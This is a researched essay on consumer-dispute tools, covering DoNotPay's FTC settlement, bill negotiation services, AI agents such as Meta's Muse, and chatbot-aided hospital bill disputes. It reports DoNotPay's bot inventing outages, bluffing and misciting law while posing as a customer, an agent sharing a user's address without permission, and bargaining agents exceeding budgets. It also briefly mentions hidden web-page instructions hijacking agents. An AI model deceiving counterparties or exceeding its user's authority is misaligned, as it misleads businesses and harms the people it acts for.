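Garattoni also reports that DoNotPay claimed a success rate of 65% to 70%, while 62% of its reviewers on Trustpilot gave it one star. These figures don't necessarily conflict, since the company never said how it chose which cases to count, and unhappy customers are more likely to leave reviews.

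The courtroom plan attracted critics who began testing the products DoNotPay already sold. Kathryn Tewson, a paralegal, tried several of its legal features and published her findings on the website Techdirt in January 2023. She doubted that software was writing all the documents, partly because some didn't appear immediately. The FTC did not address this suspicion in its complaint. If people wrote some of the documents, DoNotPay was closer to the hybrid services that negotiate bills than to the automated lawyer it advertised.

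### The private lawsuits

Jonathan Faridian, a Californian customer, sued DoNotPay in March 2023 on behalf of all its subscribers in the state. He had used the service for tasks including demand letters, company agreements, a small claims filing and a job discrimination complaint. According to the lawsuit, the demand letters came back to his house undelivered, and he opened one to find a page that was blank except for his name. He feared he had lost the right to sue because of the delay. An agreement for his planned marketing business got the parties' names wrong and didn't seem to fit the business at all.

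Edelson, the law firm that represented him, also described two parking cases. One customer wrote in an online review that his fines went up because DoNotPay failed to respond to a summons. Another wanted to argue that she wasn't at fault, but the service's letter admitted fault and she had to pay $114. These allegations are unproven, and a law firm looking for clients' complaints will naturally find the worst ones. Still, the cases show how an automated appeal can leave a motorist worse off than if she had paid at once.

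The case moved to federal court, where the two sides disclosed a settlement in principle in June 2024, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' DoNotPay reaches settlement in suit*. The terms aren't public.

MillerKing, a Chicago firm with six lawyers, also sued in March 2023, claiming that DoNotPay was unfairly competing with licensed law firms. Chief Judge Nancy Rosenstengel dismissed the suit that November because the firm hadn't shown any harm to itself. It had not identified any lost revenue, or even a client who had heard of DoNotPay. It also had not claimed that people who used DoNotPay for parking tickets would otherwise have consulted a law firm.

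DoNotPay argued that it did not compete directly with MillerKing because it could not represent clients in court, offer advice, negotiate with opposing lawyers or review documents. The legal argument was sensible but hard to reconcile with the advertisements for an "AI lawyer". Rosenstengel agreed that a law firm and an online document service were too different for her to presume that one had harmed the other.

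Her ruling concerned who may sue and left open whether DoNotPay had practised law illegally. Eleven days later, Rosenstengel (2023) amended the order in *MillerKing, LLC v. DoNotPay, Inc* to make clear that any dismissal would be without prejudice, which left MillerKing free to try again. In July 2024, ClassAction.org's *AI ‘Robot Lawyer’ Not Licensed to Practice Law in Illinois* (2023) still listed the case as dismissed.

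Another suit, Lee v. DoNotPay, went to arbitration in July 2023, and the plaintiff then withdrew it, according to LawNext's *In Case of Real Lawyers Against a Robot Lawyer* (2023). DoNotPay was trying to send Faridian's case to arbitration too.

None of these suits produced a ruling on the quality of the documents or on whether DoNotPay needed a law licence. The FTC did not address licensing either, because it does not enforce state licensing rules. Ferguson wrote that his vote should not be taken as support for the California Bar's claim. He doubted that aggressively protecting lawyers' monopoly would serve the public if a company built software that gave accurate legal advice, or honestly advertised software that fell short of that.

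### What the order requires

The FTC published the proposed settlement for comment in September 2024 and later approved it unchanged. The complaint and final order are dated January 14, 2025, although the FTC says the commissioners voted 5–0 on January 16. Michael Ryan Money's *DoNotPay Review* dates the final order to February, presumably because the FTC announced it then.

DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The only findings in the FTC order concern the company's identity and the agency's authority to act. No court has tested the other allegations in the complaint.

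The order bars DoNotPay from claiming that its service works like a human lawyer unless it has competent and reliable evidence. That evidence must be tests, studies or other evidence based on professional expertise, conducted and evaluated objectively by qualified people using methods their profession accepts. The same standard applies to claims about how well its services do any kind of professional work, such as accounting or architecture.

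The order would probably cover a success rate for legal disputes. If DoNotPay wanted to advertise again that 64% of its parking appeals succeed, it would need reliable records of the outcomes, and a spreadsheet of customers who wrote in to say they won would hardly be enough. The claim also couldn't be misleading. A regulator could reasonably object to an accurate rate that covered only the easiest cases, although the order doesn't specifically require the company to publish a base rate or disclose how it selected its cases.

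DoNotPay also had 180 days, until July 13, 2025, to email everyone who first subscribed between January 1, 2021 and December 31, 2023 and whose email address it had. The FTC's *DoNotPay, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) describes this email as notice of the order and settlement. Elsewhere, the FTC described it as a warning about the limitations of the legal features.

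The prescribed email is a weak warning. It says that the FTC considered some advertising false or unsupported and that DoNotPay has agreed to change it. It doesn't mention refunds or suggest that customers have a lawyer review a contract or custody agreement they may already have signed. A customer could think the dispute was only about advertising and not realize she should check her documents.

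The FTC may spend the $193,000 on refunds or other relief for consumers, and anything left over goes to the US Treasury. For ten years, DoNotPay must keep records of complaints and refund requests, among other things. It must also keep any test results that contradict its advertising. The order runs for 20 years, until January 2045, and longer if the FTC goes to court over a violation.

### Objections from both sides

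The FTC received five public comments and published replies to four. In its replies, the FTC (2025) rejected every request for tougher terms. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, wanted DoNotPay to carry clear disclaimers about possible errors in its legal advice, explain how its AI works and collect less personal data. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, another advocacy group, wanted audits before a product's release and throughout its use, along with independent evaluations from the developer of the underlying AI system. An anonymous commenter asked for a criminal penalty, which the agency has no power to impose.

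The FTC answered that its ban on unsupported claims was enough to stop the deception and that the other measures went beyond what it had alleged. This is a fair reading of its powers in an advertising case, but the order regulates what DoNotPay says about its product more than the product. The company could keep selling an untested letter generator as long as it didn't exaggerate what the letters could do. An audit would have addressed the lack of testing directly and might have produced the first independent figures on the documents' accuracy.

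Artificial Lawyer's *FTC Sanctions Vs DoNotPay Miss The Bigger Problem* (2024) criticized the sanctions from the opposite direction, arguing that the larger problem was protectionist bar associations that keep ordinary people from getting legal help. The commissioners had some sympathy for this view. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, joined by the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, wrote that the settlement did not mean consumers should use expensive professionals. She also pointed to Utah, which lets approved companies test new legal services under supervision.

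Lawyers are expensive, which is a good reason to allow cheap legal software, but that doesn't excuse making false claims to sell it. People who can't afford a lawyer are also less able to deal with the consequences of a defective document.

### Since the order

DoNotPay's first compliance report to the FTC was due in January 2026, along with a report on how many customers it had identified for the notices. It must file further compliance reports each year for three years. The order does not require anyone to publish these reports.

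At the end of January 2026, the FTC's page on the case listed no refunds and no changes to the order. An April 2026 FTC list of the agency's AI cases had nothing on DoNotPay after January 2025. There is no public sign that the agency has sent the money to consumers, though it could have done so without updating either page.

The settlement did not require DoNotPay to close or to withdraw any product. It is less clear which legal services the company still sells. DoNotPay said in 2024 that it had discontinued the services in the complaint, but a 2026 update to Michael Ryan Money's review still warns readers that a DoNotPay document could be invalid and cause them to lose a case.

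## Negotiating bills and cancelling subscriptions

In December 2022, Joshua Browder posted a video of a DoNotPay bot winning one of the company's own engineers a discount of $10 a month from Comcast, a US cable company that sells internet service as Xfinity.

Unlike a driver with valid grounds for contesting a parking ticket, a customer who wants a lower internet bill usually has no right to one. She owes the price she agreed to pay, and the company cuts it only if it fears losing her or gives discounts to anyone who asks. She has a stronger case if the bill is wrong or the service has failed. Otherwise, a tool should be judged by how much more it saves her than she would have saved by asking for a discount herself.

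### The Comcast demonstration

The engineer told the bot to lower his bill but keep his current plan, according to Vice's *ChatGPT Can Negotiate Comcast Bills Down For You*. The bot opened a chat with Comcast's automated assistant and eventually reached a human agent, Gizmodo reported. It then sent a long complaint in the engineer's name. The transcript in Boing Boing's *Watch this AI negotiate a Comcast bill reduction* (2022) shows several kinds of pressure in that one message:

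| Move | What the bot wrote | Kind of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Outages | The internet failed for 2.5 hours on November 11 and 3 hours on December 3, costing him wages and contracts | False statement |
| Lawsuits | Comcast had faced multiple lawsuits over similar issues | Support for a claim that didn't exist |
| Legal action | He might sue | Bluff |
| Legal citation | Section 5(a) of the FTC Act bans unfair practices | Misused law |
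| Leaving | He would switch providers immediately | Probably a bluff |

Rella (2022), in *This Bot Will Argue With Your Internet Provider For You*, reported that Browder said on Twitter the bot had "exaggerated the Internet outages, similar to how a customer would". That suggests there were real outages, but he admitted to Vice that nobody had told the bot about any and that "it made it up". The times in the bot's message were a clue, since one outage was in Pacific time and the other in Eastern time, though both had supposedly hit the same home.

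The legal threats were also baseless. A customer can't sue over wages lost in an imaginary outage, or under Section 5, which only the FTC enforces, as it later did against DoNotPay. The engineer may have been willing to leave Comcast, but his instruction to keep the plan suggests otherwise.

It isn't clear that this pressure worked. In the published exchange, the company's agent thanked the bot, confirmed the customer's name and address, looked for deals and offered $10 off the same plan, without mentioning the outages or the threats. According to Billshark's *Bill Negotiation Services*, written to sell such a service, internet and cable companies routinely offer better rates to customers who ask, so a polite one-line request might have got the same $10. Business Insider's bot used similar tactics and got nothing.

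The bot may even have settled for too little, because it accepted the offer at once. Yahya Mokhtarzada, a cofounder of Rocket Money, says in AARP's *Saving 4400 in a day* that companies "will never offer their best deal first". He has an interest in saying this because he sells negotiation, but a bot that accepts the first discount can't find out whether a better one was available.

The discount was worth $120 over a year. Newsy's *Polite Chatbot Can Haggle With Your Cable Company To Lower Your Bill* put the price of DoNotPay at $36 a year, which would have left a paying customer $84 ahead. The FTC later described a price of $36 every two months, or $216 a year. At that price she would have lost $96, unless she also used the membership for other things.

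Browder promised to "sterilize outputs before launch". He told Roth (2022), in *DoNotPay is launching an AI chatbot that can negotiate your bills*, that the final version would not exaggerate facts and would stop to ask the user for any information it lacked. DoNotPay would also make the bot less polite and fix errors such as leaving "[insert email address]" in a message. But the bot would still cite laws and make emotional appeals, and Browder told Vice it would still threaten to leave.

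Those changes would have removed the false claims about outages but kept the bluffs and the legal citations. Language models are prone to inventing such citations. Browder played down the model's role, telling Vice that DoNotPay used it only for pleasantries and for responding to companies. But in the demonstration, the model also supplied the facts of the complaint.

### Services with human negotiators

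Bill negotiation was already a business by then, with people doing the negotiating. Rocket Money's staff contact the provider and accept the largest discount that doesn't downgrade the customer's plan, according to Rocket Money's *Bill Negotiation savings process*. Billshark's staff also negotiate by phone, and the company says they use no deceptive tactics. At Trim, a budgeting service founded in 2015, negotiators ask for a one-time credit if the customer is already on the cheapest plan, according to Trim's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

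These services have mostly charged a share of what they save. Rocket Money takes 35% to 60% of the first year's savings. Billshark takes 40% of up to two years' savings, according to its replies to consumers on the Better Business Bureau's page *Billshark Complaints*. Trim is free for customers of OneMain, the lender that bought it in 2021. For other people, reviewers have put its fee at 15% (The Ways to Wealth) and 33% (Greenlight).

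Conger (2026), a Rocket Money copywriter, gives the company's own savings figures in *Best Bill Negotiation Services 2026*, where he ranks Rocket Money first. OneMain (2021) gave Trim's own savings figures in the press release announcing its purchase of Trim.

| | Rocket Money | Billshark | Trim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed success rate | 90% | 90% | None given |
| Claimed average saving | $105 a year per successful negotiation | $450 per successful negotiation | About $90 a year per first negotiation |
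| Saving stated before fees? | Apparently | Apparently | Yes |

Rocket Money's 90% success rate counts only negotiations for which the company had all the information it needed, and Conger notes in a footnote that nobody has independently verified the figure. Suppose 100 customers ask for help, 20 of them leave out a password or an account number, and the staff succeed for 72 of the other 80. The company can report a 90% success rate although 28 of the 100 customers saved nothing. The rate therefore doesn't measure how likely a new customer is to save money.

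The average savings also need adjusting. After a fee of 35% to 60%, a $105 saving leaves the customer with $42 to $68. Billshark's $450 average may cover more than a year, because the company charges for up to two. Consumer Reports' *Bill Negotiator* advertises average savings of $304 a year from the same company. That figure appears on a page selling Billshark's service under the Consumer Reports name and isn't a test result.

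Trim calculates average annual savings more strictly in one respect, because it includes customers who saved nothing. But it leaves out people who joined and never used the service, and it assumes that every bill it lowered would otherwise have stayed at the old price for 12 months.

In an example from Consumer Reports, Billshark cuts a customer's bill by $20 a month for a year, saving her $240, and charges her $96. She is $144 better off if she would never have called her provider herself, but if she would have called and got the same discount, she has paid $96 to avoid the phone call.

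Most people can't know in advance whether their own call would work. If Billshark's 90% success rate is accurate, a customer seeking the $240 discount would keep an average of about $130 (90% of $144). She would do as well calling for herself if she had a 54% chance of getting the full $240. An independent estimate of how often ordinary callers succeed would therefore be more useful than another vendor's success rate, but none of these companies publishes one.

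### How the fee can exceed the saving

A percentage fee seems to protect customers, since a company that saves them nothing earns nothing, but the company also earns more if it measures the saving from a higher starting price. One complaint in BBB's *Rocket Money Inc Complaints* describes a customer who normally paid $69.99 a month for internet, but whose bill had risen to $89.99 because of a late fee. Rocket Money reduced the bill by $30, calculated a saving of $360 a year from the inflated amount, and charged 30% of it, or $108. Measured from the normal price, the customer was saving $10 a month, or $120 a year, so only $12 remained after the fee. Rocket Money replied that a support agent had resolved the problem, but did not say how.

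A Billshark customer complained about an invoice based on $600 of savings when his bill had changed by less than $10. Billshark first explained that it compares the new rate with the provider's standard price, not with the previous bill. This can be reasonable. If a promotion is about to expire and a customer's bill would rise from $70 to $95, a negotiator who keeps it at $70 saves her $25 a month, even though her bill stays the same. In this case, however, Billshark found an error in its calculation after the customer sent his statements, and it reduced the invoice.

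Both cases are one-sided accounts that the BBB doesn't verify. The BBB listed 75 complaints against Billshark over three years and 273 against Rocket Money, but not how many negotiations each company had handled, so the totals don't show how common such errors are. Of the ten recent complaints shown for Rocket Money, only two concerned negotiation. Most of the others came from people who said the company had charged them for a membership they had cancelled or never wanted.

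Customers may also have to pay the fee before they can check that their bill went down. Rocket Money charges it 48 hours after completing a negotiation, unless the customer has arranged a payment plan, but told one complainant that a discount could take one or two billing cycles to appear. Once charged, the fee is not refundable, according to Rocket Money's *Bill negotiation charge*.

The most detailed criticism is in *In the Matter of Rocket Companies, Inc* (2022). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the advocacy group that later asked for tougher terms in the DoNotPay settlement, sent this complaint to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator of consumer finance. EPIC alleged that Rocket Money steered users towards a 50% fee and hid the 30% minimum behind a small grey link to a second screen, where a note told them that most people picked 50%.

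EPIC also objected to Rocket Money charging upfront for a year's savings. At a 50% fee, the customer doesn't break even until the sixth month. In EPIC's example, a woman who will move out in three months would pay $120 to save $60 if Rocket Money cut her electricity bill by $20 a month. She could ask in writing for a refund of the unused months within 30 days of cancelling, but at the time Rocket Money gave it as credit towards future negotiations. EPIC said users had to read 18 pages of terms to learn this.

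These are allegations, and EPIC's conclusion that the service was "just the opposite" of cost-effective goes too far. A customer who doesn't move or cancel during the 12 months still keeps half the saving. But the complaint's objection to the upfront charge is persuasive, because the company could have collected its share each month as the savings arrived. Billshark says it gives a prorated refund to customers who move or cancel early, if they ask for it.

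### Agents that search the inbox and make the call

AI agents are meant to do this work without taking a percentage. Meta launched its agent, Muse, in September 2026. Meta told NPR, the US public radio network, that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada created a Muse agent in the first month and a half (NPR's *AI agents can save you money*, published by NEPM).

One of them was Bob Lindsey, a retired man in Houston who had asked Muse to clear out his old emails. Muse found that he had bought two dress shirts for about $70 and that the shop was now advertising them for less. He asked customer service to match the lower price, as Muse suggested, but the shop refused. Muse then drafted a request for a one-time courtesy exception. Lindsey sent it and got $54.11 back.

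As far as the report shows, Lindsey had no right to the money, and the shop had already refused, but the agent's honest request worked. Lindsey said he could have done it himself but "never would have thought of it". Without the agent, he realistically had no chance of getting the money, because he wouldn't have asked. Much of the benefit of giving an agent access to someone's inbox may come from its noticing small sums like this, before any negotiating starts.

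Muse can also phone companies. According to Tom's Guide's *Meta’s Muse can now handle your phone call chores for you*, the user describes the task, and the agent finds the number, decides what information to give, works through the recorded menus and waits on hold. Lindsey used it to cancel one subscription and negotiate a lower price for another, which he said would save him about $500 a year. Calls require a paid plan, starting at $20 a month. Paying $20 a month all year just for this feature would reduce his savings to about $260, but someone with only two calls to make could subscribe for one month and then cancel.

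The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?* describes Muse offering to phone a columnist's internet provider and ask for the retention team, the staff who try to keep customers from leaving. Human negotiators use the same tactic, and it does not require making up service outages.

Other companies sell similar agents. OpenAI has one called Dots, and Google has several features that make calls. Some of the more striking testimonials come from users of Wajo's Fo, which uses human helpers when it gets stuck. Megan Roszak told CBS News that it got her $250 back on returns she would otherwise not have pursued. Kevin Newman estimated that Fo had saved him 2,800 hours, mostly on finding advertising leads for his business and on personal tasks. That is 70 full-time working weeks, so he must be counting a lot of work he would never have done by hand. His claims about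 consumer matters were smaller and easier to believe, including $60 from a settlement with Time Warner.

Reporters spoke to these users, but nobody appears to have checked their savings against bills or tested the agents on a representative set of disputes. Pine's 93% success rate for lowering bills is also the company's own figure. Business Insider's failed call is independent evidence, but it was a single call made with an agent the reporter had set up herself. The hybrids are especially hard to evaluate, because a good result could come from Wajo's assistants rather than its software.

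The companies that run these agents may also have interests that conflict with their users'. Lindsay Owens, who runs Groundwork Collaborative, warned CBS News that companies could steer users towards products that earn them a commission. An agent that charges a share of savings may overstate the saving, and a free one may recommend a new internet plan because someone pays for the referral. The user would find this hard to spot, since the plan might be cheaper than her current one but not the cheapest available.

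### Cancelling subscriptions

A service or agent cancels a subscription roughly as the customer would, by logging in and clicking through the cancellation pages, sending a written notice, or phoning the company and refusing its offers until someone closes the account. Trim has offered cancellations for free. Billshark charges $9 for each one, according to Money Crashers' *The Best Bill Negotiation Services*. Rocket Money includes them in a membership that costs $6 to $12 a month, so someone who joins to cancel one subscription must also cancel the membership to stop paying.

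Cancelling often turns into a negotiation. An AARP writer who spent a day cutting expenses noticed that the first click on "cancel" brought a reminder of how good the service was, the second a modest discount, and the third a much better deal. The company can't easily tell which customers are bluffing, so it saves its better offers for those who keep clicking.

This gives an agent leverage without requiring it to lie, provided the user is willing to lose the service. But the agent needs to know which offers to accept. An agent told only to cancel should refuse a half-price offer, but if the user was hoping for a discount, that refusal ends a service she wanted to keep.

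Vendors can easily overstate what a cancellation is worth. Trim values it at a full year's cost unless it learns that the subscription would have ended sooner. A user who would have noticed a $15 monthly charge and cancelled two months later saves only $30, but Trim would count $180. For subscriptions that people had forgotten entirely, a year's cost may understate the savings.

US regulators have tried to make cancelling easy enough that consumers don't need help. In October 2024, the FTC adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule that would have required companies to make cancelling as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds in July 2025, days before most of it was due to take effect, because the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis of the rule's costs and alternatives.

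That left the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 as the main federal law on the subject. It requires online sellers to provide a simple way to stop recurring charges but doesn't define "simple", so the FTC has to argue case by case that a company's process falls short. One such case ended in September 2025, when Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had signed people up for Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. Some states have more specific rules. California, for example, requires companies to let customers who signed up online cancel online.

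The 2010 act doesn't mention AI agents, so a company might offer customers a simple cancellation page while blocking software that tries to use it for them. Customers lose little from the block if the page really is simple. The block does more harm when the only way to cancel is a long phone call, where an agent would have been most useful.

### Why companies block agents

CBS News reports that Amazon, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase have banned agents from conducting transactions for customers. Amazon has blocked purchases by Muse in particular, while Walmart and the online-shop provider Shopify have been more welcoming, according to Mangalam in *Meta's Muse can now make your phone calls*. Tom's Guide reports that many businesses hang up on Muse because they are concerned about spam and frustrated with bots.

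Neale Mahoney, a Stanford economist who co-wrote Groundwork Collaborative's report on everyday hassles, believes companies block agents to protect revenue. His argument is strongest for cancellations and refunds, because a company that profits when customers give up has an obvious reason to exclude software that keeps trying. Whatever the motive, a block means customers have to do the work themselves again, as they did after the block on Fixed's parking appeals.

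A bank has a better reason to be cautious, because an agent that logs in with a customer's password may look no different from a thief. A malicious web page can also contain hidden instructions that the agent mistakes for its user's. Agents sometimes exceed their authority even without such an attack. One Muse user told NPR that his agent had shared his home address with a buyer on Facebook Marketplace without permission, although Meta says Muse checks with users before taking sensitive actions.

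There is little public evidence on how often agents cause trouble at banks. The Russian news site 72news.ru reported that large US banks had detected outside agents trying to act without customers' permission, but it named no banks and gave no number of cases. Wells Fargo has changed its terms so that customers who give an agent their login details are solely responsible for what it does, which protects the bank whether or not the agent was at fault. The bank also reserves the right to block any AI tool.

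Rocket Money's customers were giving human negotiators the login details for their internet accounts long before AI agents. The company also required users to connect their bank accounts through Plaid, a firm that links financial apps to banks. EPIC objected to this too, noting that Plaid had agreed to pay $58 million to settle a privacy lawsuit. AI agents increase the risk because they can act on many accounts quickly, and one agent may have access to a user's email, calendar and credit card at once.

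The security argument is much stronger for bank transfers than for streaming cancellations. A stolen transfer may be gone for good, but a customer can usually undo a mistaken cancellation by signing up again, perhaps at a higher price. A company concerned mainly with security could let agents cancel subscriptions and request refunds to the original card, but require the customer to approve any transfer elsewhere. A blanket ban on agents is harder to explain without Mahoney's argument.

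Retailers may welcome purchases by agents but not their refund requests, because they gain from sales and lose from returns. They also have to worry about false claims, which cheap software makes easier to send.

Bots may be less successful if they disclose that they are bots. DoNotPay's bot posed as the engineer. In a recreated call to a Volvo dealership that a Meta employee posted online, Muse said it was calling on his behalf and transcribing the conversation but didn't explicitly identify itself as an AI, according to Engadget's *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (2026). If businesses hang up on agents that identify themselves, developers will be tempted to make the introduction vague, which would give businesses more reason to distrust every automated caller.

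### When both sides use bots

Browder thought at least half of the Comcast conversation was with a bot. Vice noticed that the two sides kept exchanging "thank you" and "you're welcome" until, presumably, a human took over. Browder expected more of these exchanges between bots, with each side's software trying to work out the other's rules. He worried that large companies and governments would win the "arms race".

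When a company negotiates through a bot, different kinds of pressure work. Repeating a demand has no nuisance value, because the bot doesn't get tired or embarrassed and each repeat costs the company almost nothing. Emotional appeals may also fail if the bot can only choose from a fixed list of discounts. A threat to leave could still succeed if the bot is programmed to offer $10 to anyone who makes one, but an elaborate story about lost wages wouldn't increase that offer.

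Companies can also try to predict who will really leave. The Business Times reports that US retailers use AI to find out which customers will stay at a given price. Such predictions would make bluffing less effective. They might also lead a company to raise the bill of a loyal customer who never threatens to leave, because it thinks she will tolerate it.

Even if agents always win a discount, they might not make internet service cheaper overall. Suppose a provider charges 1,000 customers $70 a month but gives $10 off to the 100 who haggle, so it collects $69,000. If agents win the discount for everyone, revenue falls to $60,000, and the provider could restore it by raising the standard price to $79. Everyone would then pay $69 after the discount. The 900 people who never haggled would save $1 each, and the 100 who used to haggle would pay $9 more. Competition might stop the provider from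 recovering the whole amount, but early users' savings don't reliably predict what people would save if everyone had an agent.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu et al., 2025) reports controlled experiments in which language models bargained over consumer products, one acting for the buyer and the other for the seller. The models differed significantly in the deals they obtained. Some also made costly mistakes, such as exceeding the buyer's budget or accepting unreasonable terms.

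The gap between models matters because consumers don't choose the company's bot and may not know which model runs their own. A customer with a free agent could face a seller that pays for a better one. The overspending is more worrying because it shows that an agent may exceed a limit it has been given. For a purchase, a cap on the payment card would be safer than a limit stated in the prompt. A card cap gives less protection in a bill negotiation, where the agent might accept a smaller monthly payment in exchange for a two-year contract.

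Haggling over the price of a product only roughly resembles a call to Comcast, where the representative may be limited to a few set promotions. The experiments are also simulations, so no one risks losing internet service if the bargaining fails. They are better evidence that agents differ and make mistakes than of how much a household would save.

Price alone is also an incomplete measure of a negotiating bot. DoNotPay's bot did well on price, saving $120 a year in a few minutes' chat, but its invented outages and its bluffs would both count as lies under PieArena's definition.

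## Medical bills and insurance denials

Customers who haggle over an internet bill are usually asking for a favour, but patients who dispute a hospital bill may have a right to pay less. The hospital may have charged them twice for something, used the wrong code or billed for treatment they never had. If their insurer has refused to pay, their policy may entitle them to that money too. Both kinds of dispute depend on technical rules that few patients know, so a chatbot that can explain the rules could be more useful here than it was with Comcast.

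### The $195,628 bill

In June 2025, a 62-year-old triathlete had a heart attack after running a 5K. Staff at Community Memorial Hospital in Ventura, California, tried for four hours to save him, and six weeks later the hospital billed his family $195,628. He had let his health insurance lapse while looking for a cheaper policy. His widow planned to pay the bill from his life insurance until a relative advised her to wait, according to Briefly's *I used Claude to negotiate $163,000 off a family member's hospital bill*, an extract from the relative's Business Insider essay. Moneywise's *New York man lost brother-in-law to a heart attack* names the relative as Matt Rosenberg, who also told the story on Threads.

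Rosenberg first needed a bill that a chatbot could check. The original gave only broad categories, such as $70,000 for cardiology. When he asked for an itemised version, he got a longer list in the hospital's internal codes. The hospital blamed upgraded computers and took some time to produce the CPT codes, the standard numbers that US hospitals and doctors use for procedures. Rosenberg then had Claude compare these codes with the billing rules of Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over.

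The biggest problem Claude found was that the hospital had charged for a "master procedure" and then again for each of its components. Medicare would have rejected about $100,000 of these charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Grieving family uses AI chatbot to cut hospital bill*. Charging this way is called unbundling. It differs from duplicate billing, in which a single service is entered twice, such as two charges for one scan, though press reports call both duplicates. A careful patient can spot a duplicate herself, but she can spot unbundling only if she knows which codes belong together.

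Claude also objected that the bill included a code reserved for inpatients, according to a passage from the Threads posts that a reader quoted on the forum Hacker News (copied at frontpage). A patient becomes an inpatient only when a doctor formally admits him, and Rosenberg's brother-in-law died before that happened. The objection may have been weaker than it sounded, because Medicare makes an exception for some inpatient-only procedures performed in an emergency on a patient who dies before admission.

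For people with insurance, this classification can decide who pays. When Lauren Hughes disputed the bill for a night in an out-of-network hospital, an insurer's representative told her that things might have been different if the hospital had classed her stay as "observation", KFF Health News reported.

Another objection was that the hospital billed ventilator services on the same day as the emergency care, which Tom's Hardware says would break the rules in some circumstances. Fox News adds that the hospital charged 500% to 2,300% more than Medicare rates for supplies. Those prices are high, but they aren't coding errors. At the top of that range, an item for which Medicare pays $10 would cost $240.

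Medicare's rules may not have limited this bill, because they govern what a hospital can charge Medicare, and the patient was 62 and uninsured. Calling every departure from those rules a violation therefore overstated the family's legal case. Medicare's prices are still useful in a negotiation because, as KFF Health News' *Wrestling With a Giant* points out, the hospital already accepts them from somebody.

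### The letter and the settlement

Claude helped Rosenberg turn these findings into a letter, which Fox News says ran to six pages and cited each violation by name. The letter also threatened legal action, bad publicity and appearances before legislative committees. The hospital suggested that the family apply for charity, but Rosenberg wanted a lower price. They settled on about $33,000. Moneywise reports $37,000, but the title of Rosenberg's essay implies about $32,600.

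The coding errors can't explain the whole reduction. Removing $100,000 of unbundled charges would have left a bill of nearly $96,000, so more than $60,000 must have come off for other reasons. Business Today reports that the hospital revised several line items and reclassified some procedures, which would mean it accepted part of the analysis. But according to a Hacker News reader's summary of the thread, the family proposed a total and the hospital raised it by a few thousand dollars. If so, the hospital might have agreed to a lump sum because the letter was right, because it feared publicity or because it doubted the widow would ever pay $195,628.

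The hospital does not appear to have commented publicly. Its billing page, Community Memorial Healthcare's *Understanding Your Bill*, says that every uninsured patient gets a discount before the first statement goes out. Either $195,628 was the discounted price, or the billing office forgot the discount and a phone call might have lowered the bill.

No one outside the family has publicly confirmed Claude's reading of the codes. The Free Press Journal's *How This Family Reduces Hospital Bill By Over 83% Using AI Chatbot* warned that the details were uncorroborated, and the health-cost podcast An Arm and a Leg repeated the story but said it had done no reporting of its own. Rosenberg cross-checked the findings with ChatGPT and his own research. But two chatbots trained on similar text can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a professional coder's opinion would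 be.

The story has also gained details as it was retold. Fox News says Claude found charges for procedures that never happened. Nobody should have to pay for those, whatever Medicare's rules say, so they would be the strongest objection to the bill. It is odd, then, that Tom's Hardware and Moneywise don't mention them.

### Large reductions without AI

Hospitals often cut bills by similar proportions when no chatbot is involved:

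| Patient | Starting amount | Reduced to | Reduction | What came before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenberg's brother-in-law | $195,628 | About $33,000 | 83% | A letter written with Claude |
| Jan Anderson | $59,181 | $15,312 | 74% | Nothing |
| Drew Calver | $109,000 | $782 | 99% | National news coverage |
| "Lucas's" father | Over $23,000 | $6,700 | 71% | Calls from a student advocate |

Anderson's case is the most useful comparison. WUSF's *After her bout of amnesia, a $59,000 billing dispute won't go away* (2026) reports that an Arizona hospital mistakenly listed her as paying for herself and took $43,869 off her bill before she complained. The same percentage discount would have reduced the Ventura bill to about $51,000. If the hospital would have accepted roughly that from anyone who asked, the letter saved the family about $18,000 rather than $163,000, which is still a large return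 on a $20 monthly subscription.

Publicity can be very effective. Calver's bill fell within days of a report by NPR and Kaiser Health News, according to MPR News' *The amazing, disappearing hospital bill* (2018). Rosenberg's letter threatened the same kind of exposure. An advocate from a patient centre at the University of Wisconsin simply kept contacting the billing department on behalf of "Lucas", according to the Center for Patient Partnerships' *Client Story*.

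All four cases became public because something striking happened, so they don't show how often disputes succeed. A patient whose hospital ignores her letter is unlikely to write a popular thread about it. Rosenberg's case does show that a person with no medical training can use a chatbot to write a letter that a hospital takes seriously. Nobody has counted how many people sent similar letters and got nothing.

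Her savings would probably be smaller in any case. Fox News quotes an estimate from Medical Billing Advocates of America, a group that benefits if people worry about their bills, that three in four bills contain errors. It also says that bills over $10,000 contain about $1,300 of mistakes on average. Even if both figures are right, a typical correction would be about one-eightieth of the $100,000 that Claude flagged.

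Fox News also suggests a prompt that asks a chatbot to flag "suspicious" charges and draft a dispute letter, and tells readers that the AI will probably find errors. Such a prompt encourages false alarms, which do little harm if the patient just asks the billing office about the charges. But if she accuses the hospital of fraud over a legitimate charge, she may alienate the person who could have given her a discount.

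Patients can also run out of time. Community Memorial sends three statements and then passes the account to debt collectors unless the patient has arranged a payment plan. In KFF Health News' *A Billing Expert Saved Big After Finding an Incorrect Charge*, a woman who caught a mistake in her husband's emergency-room bill advises asking the hospital to pause billing as soon as the first bill arrives. More patients are likely to need this advice, since *‘Don’t pay that hospital bill’* (Kuchno, 2026) reports that influencers are now urging their followers to dispute hospital charges. A hospital has no general duty to answer each argument in a chatbot's letter, and may find it cheaper to wait and sell the debt.

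### How to appeal a denial

Insurers have less freedom to ignore people. A US insurer can refuse to pay for treatment a patient has already had, or refuse prior authorisation, the approval some plans require before treatment. In either case, the patient can usually ask the insurer to reconsider (an internal appeal) and then ask an independent organisation to review the decision (an external review).

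A patient whose claim is denied should start with the reason for the denial. A misspelt name or missing referral may need only a corrected claim from the doctor's office. If the insurer says the treatment isn't medically necessary, the patient needs medical evidence, ideally a letter from their doctor that answers the insurer's stated reason. Patients in an employer's plan can also request their claim file for free to see the information the reviewer had.

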